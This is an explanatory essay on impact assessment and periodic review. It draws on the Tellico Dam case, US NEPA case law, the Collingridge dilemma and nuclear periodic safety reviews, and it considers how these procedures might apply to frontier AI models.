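# Impact Assessment and Periodic Review for Powerful Technologies, and Their Use for Advanced AI

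## What are impact assessment and periodic review?

An impact assessment is a formal study of the likely effects of an action or technology. A developer or government agency must finish it before the decision to go ahead. A periodic review is a required re-examination, at set intervals, of something already approved or in use. Many countries require one or both for dams, nuclear plants, drugs and pesticides. *Algorithmic Impact Assessments Report* (Reisman, Schultz and colleagues, 2018) proposed a similar procedure for the automated decision systems that public agencies use. Some governments now place related duties on the developers of the most advanced AI.

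The best-known form is environmental impact assessment. The International Association for Impact Assessment (IAIA), the field's professional body, defines it in its *Principles of Environmental Impact Assessment Best Practice* as identifying, predicting, evaluating and mitigating a proposal's effects "prior to major decisions being taken and commitments made". The timing matters as much as the content, because even an accurate study comes too late to inform those decisions if construction has already begun.

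Periodic review, by contrast, examines something that already exists and has a record. Many schemes also name review triggers, which are events such as a design change or an accident that require a new assessment even if the next scheduled review isn't due.

### The steps of an assessment

The Tellico Dam in eastern Tennessee is an example of badly timed assessment. The Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA), a federally owned utility, began building the dam in 1967, nearly three years before US law required environmental assessments. A federal judge later stopped the work until TVA wrote one.

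An assessment begins with screening, which determines whether a proposal needs a study and how deep the study should go. Governments that belong to the Convention on Biological Diversity, a conservation treaty, endorsed guidelines that describe five possible results. According to the Convention's *Impact assessment*, officials may find that a project conflicts with existing law and should be dropped, needs a full assessment, needs only a limited study, needs a preliminary look before they can decide, or needs no assessment. Some countries screen with lists of project types, others with maps of sensitive areas, expert judgement or a mixture. Lists of project types are simple, but they leave out location, and the same project can do far more harm in one place than in another. Tellico would be easy to screen because its reservoir covers 14,200 acres, and any sensible size threshold should catch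 it.

The next step is scoping, in which the assessors decide which effects to study and write terms of reference, a brief against which reviewers will later check the finished report. For a dam, the brief might cover fish, farmland, water quality and the families living in the valley. The report is likely to omit anything the brief leaves out. Data & Society's *Measuring Justice* recounts how the 1970 study of the Trans-Alaska Pipeline covered ecological effects on people and wildlife but did not fully examine what the project would do to Inuit social life, even though Inuit leaders had raised that concern.

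The assessors then describe the starting state, usually called the baseline. IAIA gives this no heading of its own in its list of steps, yet every prediction depends on it, since nobody can measure a change without knowing what was there before. In August 1973 David Etnier, a biologist at the University of Tennessee, was snorkelling in the Little Tennessee River to record the fish that the reservoir would displace. He found a small one that science had never recorded, the snail darter. Lawyers had by then been fighting over TVA's environmental duties at Tellico since 1971, and rare fish in general had been an important issue between them. None of them could have named this one. (Later genetic work suggests that the snail darter may not even be a separate species, so a baseline can go on shifting for decades.)

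Prediction is the step most people associate with assessment. The assessors work out how the project would change the baseline, and over what area and time. At Tellico, both sides eventually agreed that completing the dam would wipe out the known population of snail darters. They were right about that population, but biologists later found others elsewhere in the Tennessee River system and successfully moved some fish to new rivers, so the species survived. A forecast can be correct for the area studied and still mislead about a larger question, such as whether a species will survive.

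The next step is to judge significance, meaning how much the predicted effects matter and whether they are acceptable. Science informs this judgement but does not settle it. IAIA applies it to residual impacts, the ones that remain after every practical remedy, so it places this step after mitigation. Other schemes place a first judgement earlier, to decide where remedies are worth looking for. In the Tellico case, the federal Fish and Wildlife Service listed the snail darter as endangered and designated more than sixteen miles of the river as its critical habitat. TVA rejected the agency's reading of the law and kept building.

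An assessment also compares the project with alternatives, such as another site, another design, or no project. Almost every national system now provides for this, according to IAIA's *Alternatives in Project EIA*. It credits the American system with describing alternatives as "the heart of the environmental impact statement", the full study that US law requires for major federal actions with significant environmental effects. Without this comparison, a study can only describe the damage from a choice already made. In January 1979, a committee of senior officials compared Tellico's annual cost of $7.25 million with its estimated annual benefits of $6.25 million, which showed that the dam was not worth building even before counting the harm to the fish. That comparison should have been made before construction, which had begun almost twelve years earlier.

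Mitigation means finding ways to avoid a harm or, if that isn't possible, to reduce, repair or offset it elsewhere. For a dam, this could mean moving the wall upstream, releasing water at set times or relocating fish. The assessors put all of this into a report, and outsiders comment on it. In IAIA's *Generalised EIA Process Flowchart*, the public typically takes part twice, during scoping and when reviewers examine the report. Taking part during scoping is arguably more useful, because people can still change what the assessors study.

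The decision-maker can then approve the proposal, attach conditions or reject it, and a developer whose proposal is rejected may redesign the project and submit it again. The last step is follow-up, in which inspectors check that the developer keeps to the conditions, and monitoring shows whether the real effects match the predicted ones, so that someone can deal with surprises or failed remedies in time. In practice, most national systems still concentrate on the stage before the decision, and officials tend to treat the report as an end product.

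Follow-up and periodic review overlap, but they judge a project by different standards. Follow-up holds the developer to the promises it made when the project was approved. A periodic review can assess whether the project is acceptable given what people know now, including on issues that nobody thought to cover in those promises.

### How regimes differ

Legal requirements for impact assessments can differ greatly between countries. *EIA Procedure*, by the environmental lawyers' network ELAW, compares national laws on points such as who does the screening, who prepares the study, who pays for it and whether there are rules on conflicts of interest. The builder may prepare the study, as TVA did for its own dam. The builder knows the project best and ought to pay for the study, but also wants a particular answer. Critics in the 1970s complained that published statements promoted projects when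 they should have examined them, and Data & Society notes that supporters of the Alaskan pipeline ended up using the statement to justify it.

One remedy is to split the roles. Behrens and Özcan, in *Establishing AI Risk Thresholds*, describe how nuclear regulation does this. A national agency defines how much risk is acceptable, the plant's operator has to prove that the plant stays within that limit, and inspectors check. In Britain the operator does this with a safety case, a structured argument backed by evidence that the plant is acceptably safe. The company still writes the study, but it doesn't choose the standard or decide whether it has met it.

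A more basic choice is whether the study can restrict the decision. A procedural duty requires a developer or agency to study and disclose the effects of an action, but doesn't restrict the decision. Under a substantive duty, the action may go ahead only if the developer or agency can meet a standard.

The Tellico dam was subject to both kinds of duty. The 1970 statute imposed a procedural duty, so once TVA had produced its impact statement, the judge lifted his order without finding that the dam was a good idea, and construction resumed. The Endangered Species Act of 1973 went further and required federal agencies to ensure that their actions did not jeopardise an endangered species or destroy its critical habitat. In 1978 the Supreme Court upheld an order stopping the nearly finished dam, even though TVA had completed its impact statement. According to the summary in ELR's *Tennessee Valley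 Auth. v. Hill* (1978), the Court concluded that Congress had meant endangered species to take priority over the "primary missions" of federal agencies.

Procedural duties matter as well as substantive ones, because they can operate without a standard stated in advance. A substantive duty needs such a standard, and for a new technology there may not be one.

Publishing the study matters most when the duty is procedural. If the study cannot block a project directly, much of its influence depends on outsiders, who can dispute its predictions, lobby the decision-maker or sue. A confidential study may still improve a project's design, but outsiders cannot tell whether it did.

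Regimes also differ in what reopens a decision. Some permissions expire, while others last until a trigger occurs or a scheduled review finds a problem. According to Behrens and Özcan, French nuclear operators must submit regular safety reviews, especially if they modify a plant. Sometimes only a disaster reopens a decision. The United States first introduced safety guidelines for federally owned dams in 1978, after several major failures, including the collapse of the Teton Dam in 1976.

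### The Collingridge dilemma

The usual argument for using both procedures comes from David Collingridge, a scholar of technology policy, and his 1980 book *The Social Control of Technology*. He argued that in a technology's early stages, when people could still control it, they cannot know enough about its harmful social consequences to justify doing so. By the time the consequences are plain, he wrote, "control has become costly and slow" (quoted in Genus and Stirling, *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*). Evgeny Morozov, in Edge's *What Is Your Favorite Deep, Elegant, or Beautiful Explanation?* (2012), quotes a shorter version of the first point: "When change is easy, the need for it cannot be foreseen."

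Collingridge's own example was the car. In 1908, changing how people built and used cars would have been simple, but nobody could have predicted smog or the trouble with lead in petrol. Decades later everyone could see the problems, but by then whole economies had been built around the car. Collingridge called this entrenchment. Croy (1996) explains in *Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology* that developed technologies come to depend on one another, so changing one means changing many. Genus and Stirling list the features that Collingridge thought made a technology hard to correct: long lead times, large units, heavy capital costs and reliance on specialised infrastructure. A big dam has all four. By the time the Tellico Dam case reached the Supreme Court, Congress had spent about $100 million on the project, and TVA argued that stopping made no economic sense.

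Impact assessment addresses the early half of the dilemma by requiring people to look for effects while the project is still being planned and changes are inexpensive. It can't supply knowledge that nobody has, as the snail darter showed. Periodic review addresses the later half by requiring someone to look again once there are effects to see. Owners also know from the outset that their permission is conditional, which gives them a reason to keep later changes affordable. But review doesn't make what has already been built any cheaper to change. If it comes after entrenchment, or if reviewers lack the power to demand changes, it may only record the damage.

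Collingridge put little faith in prediction. He wanted decisions that are easy to correct, where people discover a mistake quickly and can undo it at small cost. Croy objects that this flexibility is itself expensive. To decide how much flexibility to build in, a developer must predict roughly how likely and how severe mistakes will be. He adds that few technologies are as poorly understood as the car was in 1908. Someone assessing the electric car in 1990, for example, could draw on eighty years of experience with cars.

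Croy's objection seems right, and it is also a reason to use the two procedures together. Even a rough assessment helps later reviewers know what to watch and gives some idea of how much is worth spending to keep a design changeable.

### What a review can examine

A review can examine three different things, which are easy to confuse. The most obvious is the system itself, such as a dam or an AI model. An engineer inspects the dam wall for cracks, and a tester checks whether the model still behaves as it did when it was released.

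A reviewer can instead examine the developer's safety practices, including who carries out inspections, whether staff report bad news, and who has the authority to halt work. AI companies describe some of these practices in a safety framework, a published document that explains how the company assesses severe risks and what it will do about them. A reviewer can assess both whether the framework is good and whether the company follows it. An operator with good practices can still have an unsound dam, and a dam may be sound more because of luck than because of anything its operator did.

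The last object is the rule. Later in 1978, after the Tellico ruling, Congress amended the Endangered Species Act to let a committee of senior officials exempt projects from it. The committee weighed Tellico's costs against its benefits and unanimously refused an exemption. In July 1979, Congress changed the rule again, this time only for Tellico, by amending a spending bill to order the dam's completion. Nothing about the river, the fish or the dam's design contributed to this reversal. The reservoir began to fill that November.

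### Three terms from AI

An AI model is a computer program that gets its abilities from training rather than from rules written by developers. During training, developers run an enormous number of calculations that adjust the program's internal values until it performs well on a large amount of data. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Mindermann, Privitera and colleagues, 2025) describes general-purpose AI as AI that can perform a wide variety of tasks. A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose models of its time, so a model can lose the label without changing. Scoping an assessment is harder for a general-purpose model than for a dam, because the model has no single site or use.

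An evaluation is a test of what a model can do or tends to do. To measure an ability, testers might give the model several hundred programming problems and count the correct solutions. To measure a tendency, they might stage a situation in which the model could cheat and record how often it does. Evaluations supply evidence for the prediction step of an assessment, but the assessment must also predict how the model's use will affect people. Bengio, who chaired the *International AI Safety Report*, pointed out this gap when OpenAI announced its model o3. The early results were far better than any previous model's on some of the hardest tests of programming and reasoning, but there was still no public information about what o3 could do in the real world.

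A training-compute threshold is an amount of computation, measured in arithmetic operations, that lawmakers set. Developers who use more than that amount to train a model take on additional duties. In impact assessment, this is a screening criterion, much like a rule that every reservoir over a certain acreage needs a study. Developers can work out either figure before anybody knows the effects. But like any criterion based on size, the threshold doesn't account for where and how people will use the model. Bengio and colleagues point out that developers can also get better results by giving a model more computing power while it works on a problem, and the training total doesn't include that computation.

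## What does environmental law require before a project goes ahead?

The National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA), which President Nixon signed on 1 January 1970, held up the Tellico Dam until TVA wrote its impact statement. Most countries have since passed similar laws. NEPA is short and loosely worded, so for decades most of the detail came from court decisions and from regulations that the Council on Environmental Quality (CEQ), a small White House office, adopted in 1978 and withdrew in 2025.

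### From trigger to decision

NEPA requires a full environmental impact statement for "major Federal actions significantly affecting the quality of the human environment". A private company's project comes under the Act when it needs a federal permit, federal land or federal money, because an agency's decision whether to grant it is a federal action. If the project needs none of these, NEPA doesn't apply, however large the effects.

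US federal agencies list in advance the routine kinds of action that need no individual study, which are called categorical exclusions. If an action is not on the list and it is unclear whether its effects will be significant, the agency writes a short environmental assessment. This leads to either a "finding of no significant impact" or a decision to write a full environmental impact statement. The Council on Environmental Quality has estimated that about 95 per cent of reviews are categorical exclusions and fewer than 1 per cent are full statements.

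A full statement describes the project's reasonably foreseeable effects, including any harms that would be unavoidable if it went ahead. It covers the trade-off between short-term use of the environment and long-term productivity, and any resources the project would permanently commit. It also compares the project with a reasonable range of alternatives, including doing nothing. This comparison is central to the statement, but the agency has a good deal of control over it, because an alternative counts only if it serves the project's purpose, and the agency defines that purpose. For example, a pipeline is an alternative to a railway if the purpose is to get oil out of a valley, but not if the purpose is to build a railway.

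The agency first asks the public what it should study when it publishes a notice of intent. Under the CEQ regulations, which are no longer in force, the agency then had to publish a draft, take comments for at least 45 days, respond to them in the final statement and wait at least another 30 days before deciding. Each agency now sets its own procedures, and the Act itself requires a request for public comment only in the notice of intent. Judges usually refuse to hear an objection that nobody raised with the agency in time, so people have a reason to comment even when they expect the agency to ignore them.

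A statement can go out of date before the work is finished. CEQ's rules required a supplement if the agency made substantial changes to the project, or if significant new circumstances or information emerged about its effects. In *Marsh v. Oregon Natural Resources Council* (1989), a case about a partly built dam, the Supreme Court held that an agency needn't start again whenever new information appears, but must look hard at it and write a supplement if the remaining work could do significant harm of a kind or size that the first statement didn't consider. Agencies can often meet that test without writing a supplement. According to the Environmental Law Reporter's *Foundation on Economic Trends v. Bowen*, a court held in 1989 that the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of medical research, did not have to supplement its old statement on DNA research, because new developments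 had not increased the risks beyond those it had already addressed.

The duty to supplement also ends when the federal action is complete. In 2004 the Supreme Court held that a land agency had completed its action when it approved a plan for an area, so the agency did not have to supplement its assessment in response to later evidence about damage from off-road vehicles there. NEPA therefore has review triggers but no periodic review, and it does not require anyone to review a dam again once it is finished.

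### A statement for a research programme

In the early 1970s the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), which both promoted and licensed nuclear power, was developing the liquid-metal fast breeder reactor. A breeder converts uranium-238, which is common but can't sustain a chain reaction, into plutonium, which can. In about ten years, a typical breeder would make enough fuel to resupply itself and start a second reactor of similar size. The AEC agreed that it had to write an environmental impact statement for each big test plant, but it refused to write one for the programme as a whole, and the Scientists' Institute for Public Information sued.

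The AEC argued that the programme was still research, and that describing a future breeder industry would be speculation. The trial judge told the lawyers that E = mc² didn't need an impact statement, but that one was certainly needed well before a thousand breeder plants were running. He found it hard to say when between those points the duty began, but decided that it hadn't begun yet.

The D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, reversed him in *Scientists' Institute for Public Information, Inc. v. Atomic Energy Commission* (1973). The court treated research as something that affects the environment long before anyone builds a commercial plant. Once technologies work commercially, Judge J. Skelly Wright wrote, "the investment in their development acts to compel their application". Collingridge's book described the same entrenchment seven years later. Spending on breeder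 reactors also left less money for other technologies. The AEC admitted that the programme had slowed work on rival reactor designs, so research funding was in effect already determining which kinds of power plant would be built in the 1990s.

The court weighed four questions to decide when a statement is due. One was how likely the technology was to succeed commercially, and how soon. The AEC had a detailed schedule running to 1980, and Congress was providing more than $100 million a year. Another was how much anyone could usefully say about the effects. The AEC had already estimated the radioactive waste from a single commercial plant and, elsewhere, the number of plants through the year 2000. To help win funding, it had also produced a cost-benefit analysis that extended past 2000 but left out the environmental costs. The court thought that if those forecasts were good enough for Congress,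 similar forecasts of waste were good enough for a statement.

The court also asked how far the programme was closing off other options and how severe the effects would be if the technology succeeded. The answer to the first question was largely clear from the budget. On the second, the AEC expected 600,000 cubic feet of high-level waste by 2000, which would be dangerous for hundreds of years. The answers to all four of the court's questions supported writing the statement at once.

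The court did not expect much precision. NEPA "requires predictions, but not prophecy", Wright wrote, and a statement should identify what is unknown so that the agency can amend it as the programme goes on. An agency that thinks it is too early for a statement has to give its reasons and should reconsider regularly, "perhaps annual[ly]". *Application of NEPA to Long-Range Technology Development Programs* (1973), in the Environmental Law Reporter, pointed out that agencies might soon find it easier to write a statement than to write a refusal that would survive in court. It also highlighted the court's suggestion of tiered statements, with a broad one on policy early on and narrower ones later for each plant.

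The lawsuit did not stop the breeder programme. The plaintiffs hadn't asked for an injunction, and the court said it was not questioning the wisdom of the programme. Congress ended it in 1983 by cutting off funds for the demonstration plant. The AEC had forecast 49 commercial breeders in the 1980s, 453 in the 1990s and 733 in the decade after that, and the United States built none. So the court was wrong to call commercial use "far from speculative". It had taken the developer's confidence as evidence, which is understandable when the developer holds most of the information, but developers are rarely good judges of whether their own technology will fail. The mistake does little to weaken the case for an early impact statement. A public comparison with other energy sources would have been worth having in 1973 because so much money was committed to one of them.

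The four-question test did not last long in that form. In *Kleppe v. Sierra Club* (1976), the Supreme Court rejected a similar balancing test that the same appeals court had applied to coal development on the Great Plains. It held that the duty arises only when an agency makes an actual proposal, which makes it easier for research to escape study if it never leads to a proposal. In 1987, according to the Environmental Law Reporter's *Foundation on Economic Trends v. Lyng*, the D.C. Circuit excused the Department of Agriculture from writing a programme statement on its research into larger and faster-growing farm animals, because the department's choice of research goals was not a proposal of the kind NEPA covers.

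### The first release of engineered bacteria

Some bacteria that live on crops help ice form on the leaves. Two scientists at the University of California, Steven Lindow and Nickolas Panopoulos, had altered the genes of such bacteria so that they no longer did this. They wanted to spray the altered bacteria on potatoes, hoping these would crowd out the natural kind. Pendorf (1985), in *Regulating the Environmental Release of Genetically Engineered Organisms*, put frost damage to American crops at $1 billion to $3 billion a year.

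The university took NIH money for genetic research, so it needed NIH's approval. In 1976 NIH had banned all deliberate releases of engineered organisms. Two years later it gave its director the power to waive the ban. The director suggested that clearer standards for waivers might follow, but none did. When the frost experiment came before NIH's advisory committee in October 1982, members worried about the number of sites, the limited information and possible effects on rainfall. The committee still voted seven to five in favour, with two abstentions. The director sent the proposal back, the scientists cut their six sites to one, and in April 1983 the committee approved it by 19 votes to none.

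A group of environmentalists sued, and the case depended on the committee's one-sentence discussion of whether the engineered bacteria would spread. NIH's only impact statement on genetic engineering, written to accompany the 1976 ban, had named the spread of engineered organisms as a hazard and warned that ending the experiments would not end the spread. Yet all the committee recorded on the subject was that insects or wind might carry some bacteria to nearby sites, but that only small numbers would survive the trip. It had taken this sentence almost word for word from the scientists' own application.

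In *Foundation on Economic Trends v. Heckler* (D.C. Circuit, 1985), Judge Wright, who had also written the breeder opinion, found this "wholly inadequate". The committee had conceded that bacteria might escape but said nothing about what they might do. Knowing that only a small number would escape is weak reassurance, because bacteria can reproduce. NIH also couldn't simply say that the effects were unknown, since under CEQ's rules a high degree of uncertainty was itself a reason to write a full statement. The university objected that NIH had invited comments and the plaintiffs hadn't sent any. The court let them proceed anyway, because the first release of its kind was so important to the public and because NIH had identified the hazard itself and could hardly claim to be surprised by it.

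The scientists made a serious argument that bacteria much like theirs already arise in nature by mutation, with no known harm. Kimball (1985), in *Deliberate Release of Genetically Altered Frost Inhibiting Bacteria*, reports that this argument failed because the experiment rested on the hope that the engineered strain would be more stable and competitive than the natural ones. The record of introduced species gave no firm answer. Kimball notes that an imported fungus wiped out the American chestnut as a source of food and timber, while the net damage from even the notorious gypsy moth was unclear. An assessment could have included this evidence, which fairly summarized what was known.

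The court kept the experiment on hold until NIH wrote a proper environmental assessment. It lifted the trial judge's wider ban on approving other releases, but urged NIH to consider an environmental impact statement for releases in general. Kimball considered this a sensible compromise. Each release involves a different organism, and researchers about to release one know enough to assess it specifically. In the breeder case, the court had wanted a broad study early, before investment ruled out alternatives. Here the danger came from a single irreversible step, and a narrow study just before it could use much better information. A technology that combines heavy early investment with irreversible release seems to need both a broad early study and a narrow one just before release.

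Kimball also points to a large gap in the arrangement, since NIH's rules did not bind private laboratories that took no federal money. A private company took nearly the same experiment to the Environmental Protection Agency, which treated the bacteria as a pesticide. The Environmental Law Reporter's *Foundation on Economic Trends v. Thomas* records that a court upheld the agency's permit under pesticide law in 1986. The first sprayings took place in California in April 1987, almost three years later than the Berkeley scientists had planned.

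### The worst case rule

In its 1978 regulations, CEQ had already tried to stop agencies from ignoring what they didn't know. If important information about possible harm was missing, and getting it would cost far too much or nobody knew how, the agency had to weigh the need for the project against the risk of going ahead without that information. If the agency went ahead, its statement had to include a "worst case analysis" and indicate how probable the worst case was.

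Judges enforced this requirement. In 1983, one appeals court required the Army Corps of Engineers to analyse the possible loss of a supertanker's entire cargo in Galveston Bay before permitting an oil port there. Another required a land agency to analyse the possibility that its weedkillers caused cancer.

A worst-case analysis has no natural stopping point, because an opponent can always think of a bigger disaster than the one the agency described and tell a judge that the agency stopped too soon. Rosenbaum (1985), in *Amending CEQ's Worst Case Analysis Rule*, observed that people often bring NEPA suits as a tactic, arguing over procedure to make the agency drop the project. But an agency with no duty to analyze the worst case can treat an unknown effect as no effect, much as NIH did with the bacteria.

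In 1986 CEQ replaced the rule with a duty it thought agencies could carry out. The agency had to say what information was missing and why it mattered, summarise the credible scientific evidence, and evaluate the possible harm by methods that scientists generally accept. Catastrophic effects still counted as reasonably foreseeable even if their probability was low, provided the analysis was supported by credible science and wasn't "pure conjecture". This seems the better rule for an oil spill, where engineers have past spills to work from, but it is less obviously better for a technology with no record, where a developer can call a danger conjecture simply because nobody has studied it yet.

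The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, kept ordering worst case analyses after CEQ had abolished them, holding that the requirement didn't depend on CEQ's regulation (Masterman, 1989, *Worst Case Analysis*). One of those orders led to the Supreme Court's fullest account of what NEPA can and can't do.

### Uninformed or unwise

*Robertson v. Methow Valley Citizens Council* (1989) concerned a permit the Forest Service had approved for a ski resort in a sparsely populated part of Washington State. The site covered 3,900 acres of national forest and 1,165 acres of private land, according to a summary of the case by AASHTO, the association of state highway officials. The dispute was partly about mule deer. The Forest Service expected the development to reduce the local herd by about 15 per cent, while the state's game department feared a loss of more than half. The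 Ninth Circuit wanted a worst case analysis of the effect on the deer and a finished plan for protecting them.

The Supreme Court required neither. An agency has to discuss mitigation in reasonable detail, but NEPA doesn't require it to have a complete plan or to carry one out. Justice Stevens wrote that NEPA "merely prohibits uninformed—rather than unwise—agency action". He added that, after an adequate study, the Forest Service could lawfully have decided that the skiing was worth losing the entire deer herd.

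Not everyone thinks that Congress meant this. The Act opens with a declaration of environmental policy, and in the early 1970s the D.C. Circuit had left room for judges to overturn a decision that plainly gave too little weight to environmental values. In *Arbitrary and Capricious*, Houck (2020) titles his chapter on Methow Valley "The Neutering of NEPA" and one part of it "Dicta Becomes Dogma". He complains that dicta, remarks in an opinion that the court didn't need in order to decide the case, hardened into law. The complaint has some force as history, but it is harder to say what standard the judges would have applied. The Endangered Species Act gave the Tellico court a fairly definite test, whereas NEPA has only general aims, and a judge who struck down a ski resort under them would largely have been deciding for herself how to weigh deer against skiing.

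The procedure did at least put both forecasts for the deer on the public record, and a lawsuit takes time. Nobody ever built the downhill resort. It takes evidence to tell how often impact statements change decisions and how much of their effect is delay, and researchers have checked the predictions in old statements.

The 1986 rule on missing information remained in force until April 2025, when CEQ's withdrawal of its NEPA regulations took effect. President Trump had told CEQ to propose rescinding them that January, soon after a D.C. Circuit panel concluded that CEQ had never had the authority to issue binding regulations. NEPA still covers "reasonably foreseeable" effects, but no government-wide rule now defines those effects to include unlikely catastrophes.

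### Shorter statements and narrower ones

By then, Congress had limited how long the documents could be and how long agencies could take to write them. Under its 2023 amendments, a full statement can be up to 150 pages, or 300 if the project is extraordinarily complex, and the agency has two years to finish it. An environmental assessment is limited to 75 pages and one year. Agencies can extend the deadlines after consulting the applicant, and an applicant can go to court if an agency misses one. Citations and appendices don't count towards the page limits, so an agency can move much of the detail into appendices.

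The larger change came from the Supreme Court in May 2025, in *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County*. Seven Utah counties wanted an 88-mile railway to connect the Uinta Basin's oilfields to the national network, so that trains could take the crude to refineries in other states. The Surface Transportation Board, which licenses railways, wrote a statement of more than 3,600 pages and approved the line. The D.C. Circuit threw out the approval, mainly because the Board had not fully analysed the extra drilling and refining that the railway would encourage.

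All eight justices who took part voted to reverse. Faegre Drinker's *Supreme Court Decides Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County* (2025), a law firm's summary, identifies two holdings. Courts must give agencies substantial deference on a study's scope and depth, and an agency need not assess the effects of separate projects to which its own project might lead. The oil wells and refineries were separate projects, and the Board had no power over them. Distance alone doesn't exclude an effect from the study. For example, runoff that travels many miles down a river from a building site is still an effect of the site. Perkins Coie's *Supreme Court Issues “Course-Correcting” NEPA Decision* adds that a court that finds a study defective doesn't always have to suspend the approval while the agency repairs it, which may matter just as much in practice.

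Only five justices, including Justice Kavanaugh himself, joined his opinion. Justice Sotomayor, writing for the other three, thought the result followed from older cases, under which an agency needn't study effects it has no authority to prevent. The law firm Fredrikson expects lower courts to disagree about how much has changed. The difference between the two opinions could matter for a regulator with wide powers. If it could refuse a permit because of how other people would use the product, Sotomayor's reasoning would presumably require it to study those uses, while Kavanaugh's would often let it leave them out and expect a court to defer.

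The breeder decision is hard to reconcile with this. In 1973 the D.C. Circuit treated the AEC's research as an action affecting the environment because it would enable utility companies to build reactors, and a utility's reactor looks very much like a separate project. The result might still stand because the AEC would have licensed those reactors itself. But the court's reasoning, that an agency is responsible for the use of a technology it develops, now has much less support.

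For a general-purpose technology such as AI, that reasoning could exclude most of what an assessment would need to cover. The direct effects of training a model are the electricity and water it uses and the data centre itself. Most of the other effects, good and bad, come when a customer, a criminal or another company uses the model. An agency that treated each of those uses as a separate project could study the data centre thoroughly and leave out the rest. AI differs from the railway in one respect. Oil wells and refineries need their own permits, so other regulators can examine them, but a person who misuses a model doesn't apply for a permit. One could argue that this makes misuse an effect of releasing the model, like runoff from a construction site, rather than a separate project like a refinery. But a court that defers to the agency might never have to decide that question. The majority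 drew its limit from the words "proposed action", which Congress chose with dams, roads and permits in mind. Lawmakers who want an AI assessment to cover what other people do with a model would be wise to write that into the statute.

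## How do nuclear, drug and pesticide regulators assess before use and review afterwards?

NEPA lets an agency approve almost any project once it has studied the effects. Nuclear plants, drugs and pesticides come under stricter laws. These set up approval regimes, in which nobody may use the product until a regulator accepts the developer's evidence that it meets a standard. These regulators also keep some power over the product afterwards, whereas an agency's duties under NEPA end when the federal action does. How useful that power is depends partly on what happens to the product if the review is late.

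### Licensing a nuclear plant

A company that wants to run a reactor has to show how the plant would behave in accidents the plant has never had. In the United States, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) checks the company's analysis. The NRC's *Module 11A*, a paper prepared in 2010 for a visiting team of foreign experts, describes how the plants then running got their licences.

The company first applied for a construction permit and filed a preliminary safety analysis. It then applied for an operating licence and filed a final safety analysis report. This report covered the finished design, the plant's operating limits, how the plant was expected to respond to a set of hypothetical accidents, and the emergency plans. NRC staff wrote their own evaluation at each step. The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, an independent group of technical experts, reviewed both the application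 and the staff's evaluation. Anyone whose interests the plant might affect could ask for a hearing.

The preliminary analysis is the less detailed of the two documents, but it may matter more. By the time a company is ready to operate a plant, it has largely built it, so the design is harder to change, which is the problem Collingridge described.

In 2010 the advisory committee reviewed every application, including every renewal. Newsroom America's *NRC Streamlines Advisory Committee Role to Speed Advanced Nuclear Licensing* (2026) reports a new rule that narrows the committee's role, concentrating its reviews on novel reactor designs and other safety-significant questions, partly so that the NRC can meet licensing deadlines set by a presidential order.

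### The ten-yearly review

A nuclear plant's licence records what the regulator accepted at a particular time. Afterwards the plant ages, engineers modify it, other plants have accidents and the standards change. Inspectors can deal with many of these changes individually, but a dozen small modifications, each harmless on its own, may have a combined effect that nobody has assessed. Many countries therefore require a periodic safety review, which reassesses the whole plant.

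The standard guide to these reviews is IAEA's *Periodic Safety Review for Nuclear Power Plants* (2013), usually called SSG-25. The IAEA is the International Atomic Energy Agency, the intergovernmental body that publishes safety standards for nuclear power. SSG-25 recommends a review typically every ten years and divides it into fourteen "safety factors". EPRI's *Periodic Safety Reviews (PSRs)*, a reference page from an electricity research institute, lists them in five groups:

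| Group | Safety factors |
|---|---|
| The plant | Design; actual condition of safety-related parts; whether equipment is fit for the conditions it may face; ageing |
| Safety analysis | Calculated response to set accidents; estimated probability of severe accidents; hazards such as floods and fires |
| Performance and experience | The plant's safety record; lessons from other plants and from research |
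| Management | Organisation and safety culture; procedures; human factors; emergency planning |
| Environment | Radiological effects around the site |

The review therefore examines the operator's practices as well as its equipment. The operator conducts the review and remains responsible for it, though the IAEA suggests bringing in outsiders for subjects such as safety culture, where a company may find it hard to judge itself.

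The IAEA's *Periodic Safety Review of Nuclear Power Plants*, a draft revision of the guide, describes the process in four phases. The operator and the regulator first agree on the scope, the standards to apply and a cut-off date after which new standards don't count, since the review might otherwise never end. Teams then assess each safety factor separately, comparing the plant with current standards even if it opened decades ago under easier ones, and record both strengths and shortfalls. Next, the operator combines their findings in a "global assessment", because two weaknesses that look minor in separate reports can be serious together. For instance, ageing pumps are more worrying at a plant that is also short of maintenance staff. In the remaining phases, the regulator reviews the results and the two sides agree on a dated plan of work.

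If a plant under review may be breaking the terms of its licence, the operator must act immediately, without waiting for the review to finish. If the plant meets its licence but not a newer standard, the operator should propose any "reasonably practicable" improvement, or justify making none. The regulator can ask for more, and it decides whether the case on which it granted the licence still holds. An old plant doesn't have to become as safe as a new one. A serious weakness that is very expensive to fix could survive several reviews, although the operator would have to justify this in writing each time.

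The IAEA chose ten years between reviews because a good deal is likely to change in that time, including scientific knowledge, the operator's staff and the population living near the plant. It warns that a longer gap would delay the discovery of problems and lose the direct knowledge gained in the previous review. A much shorter gap would be awkward, since a review can take up to three years.

### Why the United States does it differently

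American operators don't have to carry out these reviews. Their licences instead expire after 40 years, and the NRC can renew them for 20 years at a time. In most other countries, the licence has no fixed end, but the operator has to keep completing reviews (Chopra, Diercks and colleagues, 2013, *Evaluation and Analysis of A Few International Periodic Safety Review Summary Reports*).

When the NRC wrote its renewal rule in the early 1990s, it considered a full comparison with modern standards but decided against it, arguing that it already watched the plants closely enough. Two or three resident inspectors work full time at each plant, and with visiting specialists they provide 6,000 to 10,000 hours of inspection there a year. This allows the agency to react quickly. After an automatic shutdown on 28 March 2010 revealed a problem with circuit-breaker indicators, the NRC warned other operators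 on 14 April.

That is a good argument for inspectors but a weaker one against periodic review, because the IAEA treats the review as an addition to routine inspection. A country that uses periodic review can send out the same warning in April and still reassess the whole plant later.

The US and international approaches differ more fundamentally over who has to justify a change. US law requires "adequate protection" of the public, and the NRC notes that it doesn't have to keep raising that level. Under its "backfit" rule, the agency can order a change without a cost-benefit case if a plant needs it for adequate protection or to comply with its licence. For any other change, the agency must show that the safety gain is substantial and worth the cost. Under the international approach, the operator has to look for safety gaps in each periodic review and justify any it leaves open. The US approach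 gives owners more certainty about the rules under which they invested, while periodic review makes it less likely that an old weakness will persist because nobody has made the case for fixing it.

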